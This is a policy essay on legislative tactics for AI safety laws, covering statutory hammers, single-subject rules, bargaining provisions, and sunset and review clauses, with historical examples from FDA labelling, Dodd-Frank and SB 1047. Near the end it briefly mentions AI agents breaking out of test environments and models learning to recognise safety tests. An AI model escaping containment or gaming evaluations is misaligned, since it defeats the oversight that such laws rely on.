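FDA blamed the missed date on circumstances outside its control, but said the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose" by making everyone settle their disagreements. FDA was assessing its own performance, but *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill, 1995) independently found that the hammer pushed the agency to settle the main issues and considerably strengthened its position against both the food industry and other parts of the executive branch. FDA was already keen to reform food labels, though. A hammer might do less when officials don't want to act, since if an agency never publishes a proposal, there is nothing to become final.

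Magill also found that the hammer had drawbacks, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. FDA neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some of the science. The Tan Sheet, a trade publication, reported that a 1992 act sponsored by Senator Orrin Hatch had suspended the rules for dietary supplements for a year and moved their hammer date to December 31, 1993. Legislators can postpone a hammer that binds an agency, so companies that fear one will ask them to.

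Lipton (2026) argues in *Statutory Hammers* that hammers, default rules that take effect if an agency doesn't act in time, now matter more for lawsuits than for deadlines. The paper compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform. Congress wrote strict mortgage lending standards that would take effect if the new consumer finance regulator did not replace them within 18 months. The industry sent in detailed evidence, nobody sued, and mortgage groups later warned the Supreme Court of "catastrophic consequences" if the rules were struck down. By contrast, Congress required only that the fees shops pay on debit cards be "reasonable and proportional". The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents, settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, and was still in court over it in 2026.

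Lipton argues that banks had nothing to lose by suing over card fees, because without a rule there would be no cap. But the lawsuits Lipton describes came from merchants who wanted a lower cap. Fear of a bank lawsuit may still have made the Federal Reserve more generous to banks, as Lipton suggests, but that is a narrower point. The mortgage rules also protected lenders who met certain standards from borrowers' lawsuits, which gave lenders a second reason to like the rules. The comparison supports using hammers, but it can't show how much of the difference they caused.

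There are good arguments against hammers. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) warns that a hammer can lock in a bad rule when the agency misses its deadline through no fault of its own, and that legislators may never agree on a detailed default. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) argues that penalties work best when Congress suspects an agency of shirking and the agency has enough staff. Dodd-Frank called for more than 400 agency rules within a year, and agencies had written only 224 by May 2023. Wu would rather reward punctual agencies by having courts review their rules less strictly, though this also makes it easier for poor rules to survive.

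A hammer clause in an AI law would need a carefully chosen default to apply if the agency misses its deadline. Suppose a law gives an agency two years to set tests for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the default is a ban on new models, legislators will almost certainly suspend it before it takes effect. If the default is the strictest test in any developer's published framework, every developer has a reason to publish a weaker one. The food labelling approach looks more workable. The agency would publish draft tests after a year, and the draft would become binding if the agency missed the two-year deadline. The duty to run the tests should start some months after that deadline, so that companies have time to prepare and less reason to ask for a postponement. The EU set a date for its high-risk duties but no default to apply if the standards were late, and it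 later postponed the date.

### Keeping hostile additions out

The simplest protection against an unwelcome addition is a narrow bill. House amendments must be on the bill's subject, which depends more on its text than its title. Under House precedents, members generally can't add a second proposal to a bill that makes only one, even if the second is of the same kind. If the bill already contains several related proposals, members can more easily add another. A bill that only requires developers to report incidents is therefore much harder to add to than one that also covers audits, whistleblowers and children's use of chatbots.

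California's constitution limits a statute to one subject, which its title must express, and Illinois has a similar rule for most bills. These rules stop the crudest combinations of unrelated provisions, but judges usually interpret "one subject" broadly. The rules can also hurt the bill they were supposed to protect. In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an entire crime law because legislators had combined it with unrelated provisions. Congress has no equivalent rule, so a narrow bill has little protection once it reaches the Senate.

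Party leaders can do more by limiting which amendments reach the floor, as the history of killer amendments in the House suggests. Where they can't, sponsors can agree in advance to vote together against any amendment that would break their bargain. Four senators from each party did this for an immigration bill in 2013. When Patrick Leahy sought in committee to let citizens sponsor same-sex partners for residence, Republicans in the group said this would end their support, and Democrats who agreed with Leahy said they would have to vote no. Leahy withdrew the amendment, and the Senate passed the bill 68 to 32. Strategic voting can therefore succeed when sponsors have promised it to one another and can explain it together. The bill never got a vote in the House, because House leaders had taken no part in the agreement.

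A sponsor can also put a disputed provision into a separate bill. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and in 2022 it proposed a companion directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The AI Act became law without a fight over compensation, but in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Separation protected the main law but made the disputed provision harder to pass, as it often will, because the provision was no longer attached to a more popular measure.

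### Making a law worth defending

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement and give people a reason to invest in the new one. The 1978 law that deregulated American airlines, for example, abolished the agency that had set fares. Airlines then rebuilt their routes and fleets around competition, so going back would have been expensive for them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. Almost everyone gained a little from the simpler system, but no organised group gained enough to defend it, and Congress soon began adding breaks again.

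Frontier-AI laws look more like the tax reform. They make a disaster slightly less likely, but the public can't see which disasters they prevented. A drafter can create more definite beneficiaries, such as audit firms, which would defend a duty that pays them. A regulator that collects its costs from developers, as New York's will, doesn't need a new appropriation every year. Developers that have already paid for compliance may want their rivals to pay too, as happened when the mortgage industry defended its own rules.

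Such allies have their own interests. Auditors may lobby for more audits whether or not they improve safety, and large developers may favour rules that a new competitor can't afford. A group also can't form around a duty that hasn't started. Illinois has passed an audit requirement, but auditors will have no income from it to protect until 2028.

Support from both parties may also help. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) traced federal programmes over three decades and found that Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme as its members became politically less like those of the Congress that created it.

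### Provisions written to be traded away

Some sponsors include a provision they expect to give up, hoping that opponents will spend their effort on removing it, claim a victory and accept the rest. Psychologists have found a similar effect between individuals. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and about 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, which everyone refused, and then for the zoo trip, half agreed.

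Unlike those students, legislators know the trick and deal with each other repeatedly. The veto model also gives a reason to expect less from padding a bill. A governor who will sign nothing stricter than a 6 will sign a 6 whether the sponsor started from 6 or 9. Padding helps only if it changes what the governor considers moderate or gives someone a concession to show supporters.

Nobody has a good count of how often it works to pad a bill with provisions meant to be traded away, since a sponsor who admitted to doing so would ruin the tactic. A sponsor's intent is also hard to infer from the outside. Wiener gave up several provisions of SB 1047 before the veto, but nothing suggests that he had included them for that purpose.

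The harm from adding provisions only to trade them away is easier to see. Opponents campaign against the harshest version of a bill, and people remember that version. In 2024 critics warned start-up founders that SB 1047's perjury clause could send them to prison, and Wiener spent part of that summer rebutting them. A sponsor who had written the clause only as a bargaining chip would have done themselves serious political harm. If colleagues learn that some of a sponsor's provisions are disposable, they will also push harder on the others. There is also a small risk that nobody objects and a rule no one wanted becomes law.

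A safer practice is to include only provisions worth having and decide privately which ones to give up first. In 1957, Senate Majority Leader Lyndon Johnson let the Senate remove from a civil rights bill the Attorney General's broad power to sue over segregation, and the rest became law. Supporters had wanted that power for its own sake and sought it again, and Congress granted much of it in 1964.

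### When a law should be easy to change

All of these methods protect a law from being weakened by making it harder to change, which can be a mistake when the subject changes as fast as AI. A drafter in 2021 would not have known to write about chatbots that reason for hours or agents that break out of a test environment. Bullock makes this argument from the safety side, fearing that the June federal draft could lock in a "good-but-ultimately-inadequate" framework while models become more dangerous. A rule can also become useless without anyone weakening it, for example if it requires a test that every model has learned to recognise.

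A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Such clauses have helped contested laws pass, because doubtful legislators can support a ten-year law more easily than a permanent one. But they reverse the advantage that an enacted law normally has, because opponents win if legislators do nothing.

The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, had a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it, as an amendment to a bill shielding gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then helped defeat the whole bill, 90 to 8, rather than accept the renewal, and the ban expired that September.

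Renewing an expiring law also takes time and bargaining power. Bullock notes that one section of the Great American AI Act would have renewed an expiring 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, so the sponsors of a new safety law also had to work to keep an old one in force.

A review clause requires somebody to reconsider the law by a certain date while it stays in force. This suits the problem better, because a missed review leaves the duties in place, but legislators can leave the report unread. A drafter can make the review harder to ignore by adding a hammer, a change that takes effect unless legislators act. For example, the computation threshold could fall by a set amount every two years unless the legislature voted to keep the existing one, and the agency would have to report on the likely effect beforehand. Legislators who thought the lower threshold too strict would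 then have to vote to stop it.

Sunset clauses are more useful on concessions than on duties. For example, the June federal draft limits its ban on state laws to three years. Drafters who have to accept an exemption for small developers or a grace period before fines can give it an end date, as Colorado's legislators did with the rule giving companies time to fix violations.

At the other extreme, a legislature can't amend some laws through its ordinary process. A legislature can normally repeal a statute that an earlier one passed, but California's can't amend a law that voters passed by ballot initiative unless the initiative allows it. Proposition 22, on the employment status of app-based drivers, allows amendments only by a seven-eighths vote of each house, so just over an eighth of either house can block a correction. Proposition 24, a privacy law that voters passed in the same election,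 lets a simple majority amend it as long as the change furthers the law's purpose.

An AI safety initiative could copy the privacy law's wording, which would let legislators tighten or update the rules by majority vote but require voters' approval to weaken them. A statewide initiative campaign costs millions of dollars, and companies with far more money could oppose it or sponsor a milder rival. If it passed, judges would have to decide whether each amendment furthered the law's purpose, including changes the two sides have never agreed on, such as replacing a ban on unsafe releases with a duty to publish a plan.
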